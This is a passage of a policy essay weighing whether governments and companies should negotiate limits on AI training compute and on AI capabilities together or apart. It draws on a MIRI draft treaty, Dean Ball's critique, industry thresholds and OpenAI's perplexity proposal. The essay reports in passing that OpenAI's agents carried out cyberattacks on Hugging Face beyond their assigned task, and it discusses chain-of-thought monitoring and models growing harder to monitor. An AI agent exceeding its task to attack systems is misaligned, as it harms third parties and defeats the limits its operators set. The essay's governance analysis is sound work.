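# Limits on AI Training Compute and on AI Capabilities: Negotiating Them Together or Apart

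## What compute limits and capability limits are, and what it means to bundle them

Governments and AI companies that want to restrain the most advanced AI systems can write rules about the computation used to train them or about what they can do. A compute limit forbids or restricts training a model with more than a stated amount of computation. A capability limit forbids or restricts building or using a model that can do specified things, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, or that scores above a stated level on tests. More computation has generally produced more capable models, but researchers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less, which the field calls algorithmic progress. As a result, a fixed compute limit permits somewhat more capable models each year, and reaching a fixed capability limit takes less computation.

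Negotiators could address the two limits in one package or in separate agreements. The wiser choice depends partly on bargaining and partly on how developers make and test models.

### Where each limit applies

A large language model starts as a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the network and adjusts the parameters so that it predicts the next token better. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Post-training then shapes the model to perform tasks. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as a programming problem, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Customers then run the model, often with a browser or a command line attached, and let it work through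 many steps. Running the model also takes computation, and models often do better with more of it.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, a short formula gives a good estimate of the pretraining part:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

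The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total can also be estimated from the hardware, since 16,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second do that much arithmetic in about ten weeks.

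Many large models process each token with only some of their parameters, and the formula should count only those. The formula also omits the operations a model uses to generate attempts for scoring during reinforcement learning. A compute limit must also specify whether the total includes abandoned experiments, or the running of an older model to write training text for a new one. Effective compute adjusts the raw count for algorithmic progress so that models trained with different methods can be compared. This makes it closer to a measure of training's output than the raw count, which measures only an input.

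The two limits also differ in how early anyone can tell that a model is approaching them. A developer chooses how much compute a run will use and can report the figure to a regulator before training starts. Capabilities are harder to predict. Pretraining loss falls fairly predictably, but particular skills track it less closely, and post-training can add a good deal. A capability limit on building models therefore has to rely on forecasts or tests of partly trained versions, while a limit on using them can be applied after the finished model is tested.

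Testers measure capabilities in several ways. The cheapest is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. For abilities that matter to security, testers put the model in a simulated setting, such as a mock company network, to see whether it reaches a goal. Specialists also probe models by hand, and some trials compare how people perform a task with and without a model's help. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many tests into one score. All of these results depend on the tester's effort, because better instructions, better tools or more attempts can turn a failure into a success. Passing a test therefore shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may still have it.

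A limit on either quantity can be a cap, which nobody may cross, or a trigger, which creates a duty when crossed. The examples below use invented figures.

| | Cap | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No developer may train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP | A developer planning a run above 10²⁶ FLOP must notify a regulator first |
| Capabilities | No developer may build a model that can carry out AI research unaided | A developer whose model passes a test of network intrusion must tighten security before release |

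A cap requires more confidence in the measure than a trigger does, because a badly placed cap stops a harmless project or lets a dangerous one through, while a badly placed trigger causes some unneeded paperwork or testing. The compute thresholds already in law are triggers.

### Three kinds of tie

People who argue over whether to join the two limits often have different joints in mind. There are at least three.

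*A tie in bargaining* means that there is no deal on one limit without a deal on the other, which bargaining theory calls issue linkage. Suppose one country has far more chips than its rival. The country with more chips would lose more from a compute cap, and may accept one only if its rival accepts a capability limit that the first country wants for its own reasons. Each side concedes on the issue the other cares about most. This tie applies during negotiations, before anything is signed, and does not constrain the form of the final texts.

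*A tie in law* means that both limits are in one treaty, so they enter into force together and a party that leaves one leaves the other. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies treaty practice, a state that withdraws must normally withdraw from the whole treaty unless the text provides otherwise. Drafters can loosen the tie by giving each limit its own exit clause. They can also tie two separate treaties together by providing that each lapses if the other does.

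*A tie in operation* means that crossing one limit triggers the other. A rule could require developers to test for dangerous capabilities when a training run exceeds a certain amount of compute, and could lower the compute allowed for the next run if the results are bad. Such a rule doesn't have to be negotiated, since a legislature can write it into a statute or a company can adopt it as internal policy.

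In the strict sense, bundling is the bargaining tie, which means negotiating both limits as one deal so that the parties agree to neither without the other. Separation rules out this tie and also the legal one, since it puts each limit in its own agreement, which can continue if the other ends. It still allows the operational tie. Limits could also be bundled during negotiation and separate afterwards, if two governments negotiated a single deal but signed it as two treaties and could leave either one without leaving the other.

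Most of the disagreement over bundling comes from confusing these ties. If a compute limit is of little use without capability tests, that is a reason for the operational tie, but it does not follow that the compute limit should wait until negotiators have settled the tests. The worry that a hard issue will delay an easy one counts only against the bargaining tie, and the worry that if one limit collapses the other will too counts against the legal tie. Someone can have both worries and still want compute to trigger testing.

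What bundling means in practice also depends on who the parties are. States can sign treaties, but no court can reliably force a great power to keep one, so much depends on the terms for withdrawing. Companies can move faster, but their promises are usually voluntary, and rivals that agree to hold back a product may run into competition law. Legislators can bargain among themselves and put both limits in one statute without a foreign partner, but a later majority can repeal one limit and keep the other.

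### Why the question is live in late 2026

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, which the newsletter thezvi reprinted with 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can keep up. They asked for the means to do this later, not for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By a rough count that thezvi quotes, the signers included nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The signers did not specify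 whether the tools should limit compute, capabilities or both, which probably helped the letter collect signatures.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the signers, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. Two developments had changed Amodei's mind, according to The Indian Express. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, that went beyond their assigned task. The essay proposes three steps:

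1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators a permanent place inside it, with access close to that of its own risk staff.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this is legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

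For the third step, Amodei suggests starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on AI systems that improve their successors could come later. These are all rules about what models do or how fast they improve. Amodei also supports export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which hold down China's compute without its consent. The most prominent proposal from industry therefore already separates the two, treating capabilities as a subject for negotiation and compute as a source of leverage.

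The leverage is supposed to gain time. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. If no lead feels sufficient, a plan to get ahead first and negotiate limits afterwards may never get to the negotiations. On November 30, Amodei published a sequel that sets out principles for legislation, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits of their own.

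Other company heads, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, supported the September essay, but governments did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

The White House did accept voluntary commitments. On September 29, Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment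 during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. An internal team is to check that these controls work, an outside auditor is to check them again, and an independent committee of the board is to receive the reports.

None of the accord's four layers sets a threshold for compute or capabilities, so it contains neither a cap nor a trigger of the kind discussed above. It does commit the companies to measuring capabilities and meeting regularly to set standards, both of which a capability limit would need. The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and according to its text, codifying the steps "may make sense" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

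The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in the same month, during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

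*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on November 10 that the two countries also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The next round was set for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

This agenda is modest, and none of the announced items limits compute or capabilities, though the incident channel may come closest. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need a domestic system for companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. That threshold would trigger notification based on what AI systems have done. In the same report, Chris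 McGuire, a former National Security Council official, judged that the results of the September summit might already be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows.

The months since have mostly supported that judgment. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19, days after Washington moved to tighten China's access to AI technology. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. At the regional summit in the same city, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

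At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, several Chinese experts rejected American executives' calls to slow AI development but favored cooperation on safety, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said restrictions should apply to systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals, not to AI development in general. This is an argument for capability limits over compute limits, though Gao did not use those terms.

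The United States and China already discuss AI and trade in the same talks. This is weaker than issue linkage, and neither government has said that progress on one depends on progress on the other. Trade deadlines still put pressure on the AI talks. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China has suspended its ban on exporting several critical minerals to the United States only until January 27, 2027, and that the wider trade truce expires on January 10. Trump and Xi expect to meet once more before these deadlines, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

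## The case for limiting compute on its own

The main argument for a separate compute limit is that American and Chinese negotiators have almost no written agreements on AI, so they have reason to begin with something they can count. Both governments define an arithmetic operation the same way. To limit what models can do, they would first have to agree on which abilities matter, which tests reveal them and how hard the testers must try. While they negotiate, companies keep installing chips that inspectors will later have to find. A compute cap also needs no list of dangers, because it stops a very large training run whether the model would have been good at designing viruses, breaking into networks or something nobody thought to test.

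### What makes compute suitable for a treaty

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies four properties that make computing hardware easier to govern than the data, algorithms and talent that also go into a model. Hardware is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Detectability matters most before governments sign an agreement, because a government will not give up something valuable if its rival could secretly keep the same thing. Large training clusters are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a large data center can cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and need permits and a grid connection. Sastry and colleagues add that an owner could still put a data center underground or inside another industrial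 site, and that a satellite image of a data center does not show what its chips are computing.

Chips are excludable, which means that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. Once someone publishes an algorithm, though, others can copy it almost for free. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Excludability lets negotiators reward joining with access to chips that outsiders cannot buy, and punish cheating by cutting off a member's supply.

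Because compute can be quantified, the parties can write a numerical limit into the agreement. Inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each one performs per second, whereas nobody has a good unit for research talent. But counting hardware gives the rate of computation, while a training cap applies to the total used, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that developers had no fully standardized way of measuring that total.

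Because the AI chip supply chain is concentrated, a treaty limiting compute needs fewer parties to cooperate. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) list the bottlenecks in *How to Catch a GPU*. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips require. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that with so few factories, governments could track every new AI chip, or stop production altogether if tracking failed. But nearly all of these firms are in the United States or in places friendly to it, so the Chinese government may see a treaty that relies on this concentration as much like the export controls it already faces.

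Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration of supply. They rate a finished model high only on concentration of supply, medium on excludability, and low on the other two. A single copy of a model can run on a small amount of hardware, a thief can steal it, and the harm may spread far from the computer where it runs, as when someone uses a model to design a pathogen and then shares the design. They therefore favor regulating development as well as deployment. They do not argue for regulating compute alone, and they would reserve compute controls for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance.

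### A draft treaty with numbers in it

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, turned the idea into a draft treaty, which they have since revised. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, and they define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition, each with a veto, and a technical body would run the system from day to day. The draft would limit training as follows:

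| Training run | Rule | Main reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight | Hobbyists will not cross the line by accident, and models of this size have seemed harmless |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer declares the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it | The technical body can follow how much capability a given amount of compute yields |
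| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | The line is slightly below models near the frontier in August 2025, which leaves a margin for better methods |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Ban | Developers cannot greatly upgrade models that already exist |

The cap is low enough that companies in both countries would have to stop doing training runs of a size they have already done many times. Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times as much compute as the cap allows, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run at the cap would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

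The separate limit on post-training deals with models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had publicly released the weights of many of them. A treaty cannot recall released weights, but it can limit further training, and the draft does this by counting any later training of an older model as post-training.

Scher and colleagues also set some of the rules for counting compute. They define a training run to include pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches over training settings. Developers must count either the operations performed or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so that nobody can get under the cap by changing the number format. MIRI accepts that technical ambiguities remain.

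A cap on operations fails if someone can do the arithmetic out of sight, so the draft also limits how many chips an owner may keep outside the system. Any linked group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must go into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. The two limits fit together through simple division. Working at half their peak speed in a low-precision format, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second:

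10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶ per second) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 years

A cheat who stayed below the chip limit would need two years to complete one forbidden run, but only about a week to reach 10²² FLOP. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty. The treaty would thus use the excludability of chips as an incentive to join, since countries would need to be members to keep using AI chips.

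### Why the drafters did not choose capabilities

In their note to Article IV, which contains the training limits, Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to base the limits on what the trained system can do. They use compute instead because a developer knows the size of a run in advance, but not what the model will be able to do. MIRI warns that a dangerous enough model may be impossible to contain by the time testers discover what it can do.

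Developers can forecast a large model's pretraining loss with some success by training a series of smaller models, fitting a curve to their losses and extrapolating. MIRI sees two obstacles to basing a treaty on such curves. First, a loss figure means little until someone ties it to an ability, usually through a benchmark, which may itself be a poor guide to what the model can do in practice. Second, the curves assume fixed algorithms and data quality, and both are improving quickly.

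MIRI adds that solid predictions might become possible if a halt were already in force and had effectively stopped progress on algorithms and data. If MIRI is right, a capability limit on building models becomes more workable after a halt has begun, but a package deal would require negotiators to settle that limit beforehand, when they know least. This supports agreeing on a halt first and a capability limit later, but it doesn't show that governments should leave capabilities out for good.

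The drafters also want to act before dangerous models exist because inspection is simpler then. If no existing model is dangerous, inspectors need only make sure that nobody trains one. Once a dangerous model exists, they must also supervise what people do with it, which is more intrusive. A model that can do AI research is a special problem because it could find training methods that need less hardware. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously have this ability. A year later, Amodei cited AI's growing role in building its successors as a reason to slow down. The draft lets people keep using existing models, so the case for limiting training compute alone gets weaker the longer governments wait to adopt the draft.

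Article I of the draft forbids superintelligence, which is a capability limit in form, but the drafters propose no test for it. They presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build it. The technical body may also test models trained under the treaty, use the results to revise the thresholds, and pause a monitored run that shows worrying abilities. In the terms set out earlier, this is a tie in operation. The parties would bargain over operations and chips but would not have to agree on a forbidden score or a list of forbidden skills.

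### The limit on research

Article VIII of the draft also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues include these restrictions because algorithmic progress would otherwise weaken the compute cap. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. The best-developed version of the compute-first view therefore combines two limits on inputs, compute and research, but sets no measurable limit on a model's capabilities.

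The two kinds of limits are less closely linked in law than they appear, because the drafters expect that governments would in practice spread the provisions over several agreements, as they did with nuclear weapons. The limits would still be closely linked in operation. Training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors could discover forbidden research by reading the training code.

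Restricting research as well as compute gives up much of what made a compute limit attractive, because research can't be counted. The draft restricts methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", but allows work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis as long as it does not advance general abilities. Officials would have to decide which methods and applications meet those descriptions. A FLOP count was supposed to avoid such arguments about capability, and under the research clause they would be about ideas that nobody has yet tried at scale. It is hard to argue that this would be easier to negotiate than a test score.

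Negotiators could drop the research limit and accept a weaker result. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses a compute cap of this kind as a model agreement and notes that it would not pause progress, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Finke chose it partly because the parties can relax it in steps, raising the cap when an agreed condition is met. A high enough cap amounts to ending the agreement. Slower progress and an adjustable cap may be enough for governments that want to pace development, but not for those who share MIRI's fear of superintelligence.

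Another version limits only hardware. In October 2026, members of an interdisciplinary research group described a "hardwired pause" in the Mint article *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models, some with the model's weights built into the circuit. Owners would gradually retire older chips. The members concede that a small training run on a single computer may be impossible to detect, but argue that going well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. They think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Negotiators would argue over which chips count as capable of training instead of over FLOP, and the limit would still depend on algorithmic progress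 staying slow.

### Too low or too high

Critics can point out that any compute cap will forbid harmless models if it is low and permit dangerous ones if it is high. Supporters of caps disagree on where to set them. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals with strict caps of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. The same cap can also make both errors. The 10²⁴ cap would stop a developer from training another DeepSeek-V3, which MIRI does not consider dangerous in the relevant sense, but it would permit a small specialized system, such as one for military use, that Sastry and colleagues warn could pose major risks with little compute.

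MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, and calls its own threshold a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little with the methods available when the treaty begins. It argues that this uncertainty is a reason for caution, just as a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead should brake. Governments can raise a cap that proves too low, but one that proves too high might allow something they cannot undo. The draft treaty tries to limit the burden of this caution by letting people keep the models they have, allowing the technical body to exempt activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology, and allowing the thresholds to change.

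This is a good argument for erring on the low side if one believes the cliff exists. It does little to show that 10²⁴ is better than 10²³ or 10²⁵, and it will not persuade a government that sees superintelligence as far off or as something it wants to win.

The cap would also be harder to adjust than it sounds. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. If the limits on research were not fully effective, the cap would have to be lowered repeatedly, and either government could block each reduction. Part of the original margin is already gone. At the rate of progress the drafters assumed, 10²⁴ FLOP now achieves roughly what took 4 × 10²⁴ in August 2025, and MIRI thinks recent progress has been faster. MIRI did allow for a delay of one or two years before the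 treaty took effect, and that period has already begun.

Lowering the compute threshold to restore the margin would make the treaty harder to enforce. MIRI notes that 100,000 chips working on a 10²⁶ FLOP run are far more noticeable than 1,000 chips working on a 10²⁴ FLOP run, and that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters as small as 16 H100s. MIRI chose the lower threshold anyway. Its cap therefore has to cover clusters that would fit in an ordinary building, as well as the giant data centers where frontier companies train their models and where compute is easiest to detect.

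## The case for limiting capabilities on their own

Supporters of a capability limit take the search for ever smaller clusters as a sign that a compute cap restricts the wrong thing. The harm comes from a model's ability to break into a hospital's network or help someone design a pathogen, however much compute went into training it, so they would limit those abilities directly. Such a limit leaves harmless models of any size unrestricted, treats a company that reaches a dangerous ability through clever methods the same as one that uses a giant data center, and doesn't have to be lowered as methods improve.

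On this view, an agreement that limits capabilities directly doesn't need a limit on compute, which is a poor proxy for them. If the deal included one, negotiators would spend time on a number that starts to become outdated as soon as they agree on it. They would also have to negotiate over the supply of chips, which is already in dispute between the United States and China.

### Why a compute threshold ages

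The policy analyst Dean Ball argued against using training compute as a proxy for capabilities in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024). He accepts that officials need a simple measure of a complicated industry and that compute looked like a natural choice. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act places additional duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

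Ball's main point is that developers will train the same model with less compute if they can, even without regulation, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so. American banking law regulates banks differently according to their size, and this works tolerably well because companies generally want to grow, whereas compute is a cost they want to cut. Startups, universities and Chinese companies under export controls have little compute and must use it efficiently, while at Google or OpenAI a tiny gain in efficiency can save millions of dollars.

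Some of Ball's evidence is weaker than it looks. Ball cites an open model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about 1/18 as many parameters, but a model that size uses just as much training compute if it trains on 18 times as many tokens. A better example is Sakana AI, a Japanese company that merged open models into a new one that outperformed them on benchmarks. Sakana did not have to train anything from scratch, so very little of its work would have counted toward a limit on training runs.

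A regulator can respond to growing efficiency by raising the compute threshold with the frontier or by keeping it fixed, and Ball dislikes both options. A rising threshold covers only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less compute. Ball saw little value in this because the largest companies already took safety seriously. A fixed threshold covers more and more of the industry as chips get cheaper, which Ball thought too burdensome because advanced AI had so far done little obvious harm. Both judgments look weaker now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face.

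The point about incentives has held up better. It applies more strongly to a cap than to the triggers Ball discussed, because developers under a cap can advance only by becoming more efficient.

Ball's argument removes a reason to rely on compute, but it doesn't show that governments should cap capabilities, and Ball did not propose this. The post recommends adapting existing law, developing voluntary standards for testing, and keeping reporting requirements for the largest training runs. A year later, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that rules should cover large AI developers, not particular models or uses. The measure of capability needed for a cap would have to come from someone else.

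### The thresholds companies already use

AI companies have some practice with such measures. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry association, capability thresholds are the most common kind in the frameworks companies use to manage severe risks. The brief weighs them against two alternatives:

- *Compute thresholds* are easy to measure but can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones, so the Forum considers them at best a first filter.
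- *Risk thresholds* set an acceptable probability and size of harm, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures per flight hour. They are closest to what the public cares about, but nobody has the failure data for AI that aviation has built up.

A capability threshold specifies an ability that would be unacceptable without safeguards, such as giving clear instructions for making a deadly and contagious pathogen. It is closer to the hazard than compute and easier to measure than risk, so the Forum regards it as an effective compromise. But the Forum cautions that capability thresholds alone may not account for how people would use a system after its release. The ability to find flaws in software, for example, helps defenders repair networks and attackers break into them, so a limit on building models with that ability would block both uses.

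These thresholds trigger a requirement for safeguards, and a company that adds strong enough ones may go ahead. Each company also writes its own thresholds and judges its own models, and the Forum leaves open how to determine that a model has crossed one. Managers can settle that question within a company, but nobody can settle it for two governments that suspect each other of cheating. The frameworks are therefore poor evidence that rival governments could agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

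### OpenAI's ceiling

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed something closer to a shared cap. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, made the case in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published on November 22. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and to commit to staying within them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. The industry would then set the next limit in the same way.

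Perplexity restates pretraining loss on a different scale. Before each token, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average, over N tokens of text, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual token | earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki gives the loss figures below, which OpenAI measured on its own code. The perplexities assume that the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual.

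| Loss | Perplexity | Model | Abilities Pachocki ties to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning, which led to today's reasoning models |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Recent models | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A model OpenAI does not name | A run of groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
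| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Future models | Further transformative abilities, so far unknown |

Pachocki prefers loss to benchmarks because benchmarks stop being useful as models improve. Most of today's tests would make little sense for GPT-2, and the tests of GPT-2's time were largely saturated by around GPT-4. OpenAI has tracked loss throughout. In Pachocki's account, pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and later steps draw them out for particular uses, so a measure of pretraining covers abilities that nobody has yet thought to test.

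Loss also has an advantage over compute, because it falls when a developer finds a better pretraining method, while the operation count does not change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a researcher at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, speaking in a personal capacity. The researcher doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing but considers it much better than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute. A loss ceiling therefore meets Ball's objection, at least for pretraining.

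The proposal's urgency comes from OpenAI's experience with mathematics. The company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, but the groundbreaking results began only when it upgraded to the model at about 0.76. Pachocki thinks research on pretraining could accelerate just as suddenly, perhaps as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

The same history shows that the loss figures are poor predictors of ability. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels of loss. The 0.68 to 0.70 window is an extrapolation, and Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) makes clear that it is not the ceiling Pachocki wants the industry to adopt. A loss ceiling would be an odd capability limit, because it isn't tied to any specific ability. Like a compute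 cap, it would hold back dangers that nobody had listed, and negotiators would again have to guess where to set it.

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. The first is that results are hard to compare between companies. Developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different text, and OpenAI's figures come from an internal codebase. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens tend to raise the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. Pachocki expects that companies could find measures that work across companies if they agreed to be open with one another.

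The second weakness, which MIRI also pointed out, is that loss does not correspond to any task people care about. A more damaging concession is that loss misses advances outside pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning has made models far more capable without reducing their perplexity. thezvi concludes from OpenAI's graph that pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. A loss cap set slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of that progress. Anthropic objected in December that loss misses much of what makes models capable. A loss cap could also lead companies to store up pretraining advances to use once it lifts.

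Finally, nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach. This floor is above zero because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. Near the floor, small gains in loss correspond to large gains in intelligence. To use invented figures, a model that improves from 0.76 to 0.70 closes 38% of the remaining distance if the floor is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30. Negotiators choosing between limits of 0.72 and 0.70 therefore could not tell how much they were conceding.

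Much therefore depends on Pachocki's "other measurements", which the essay does not specify but which would have to cover post-training. If they are benchmarks, the parties will again have to argue about which tests to use and how much effort to put into them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, widened the proposal in an OpenAI statement on November 30. They want limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, so the test for passing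 the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor them.

Altman and Brockman call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ, but a limit defined relative to human ability needs a scale that also measures people. They do not explain what loss would match human ability or how far below that loss a model might go.

They want a common standard because caution would put each company at less of a disadvantage if every company observed the same limits. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and says this hurt it competitively.

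Neither text gives a number. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki did not say when a limit might take effect. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the essay does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman narrow the milestone to monitoring, but they name no judge or penalty, and they accept that interpreting the standards will take some judgment. Altman has suggested discussing perplexity under the voluntary September accord with the White House. As things stand, each company would decide whether its own monitoring was good enough to continue. MIRI's draft treaty on compute is much more developed on these points, with a threshold, a technical body and inspectors.

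### A ban on a class of systems

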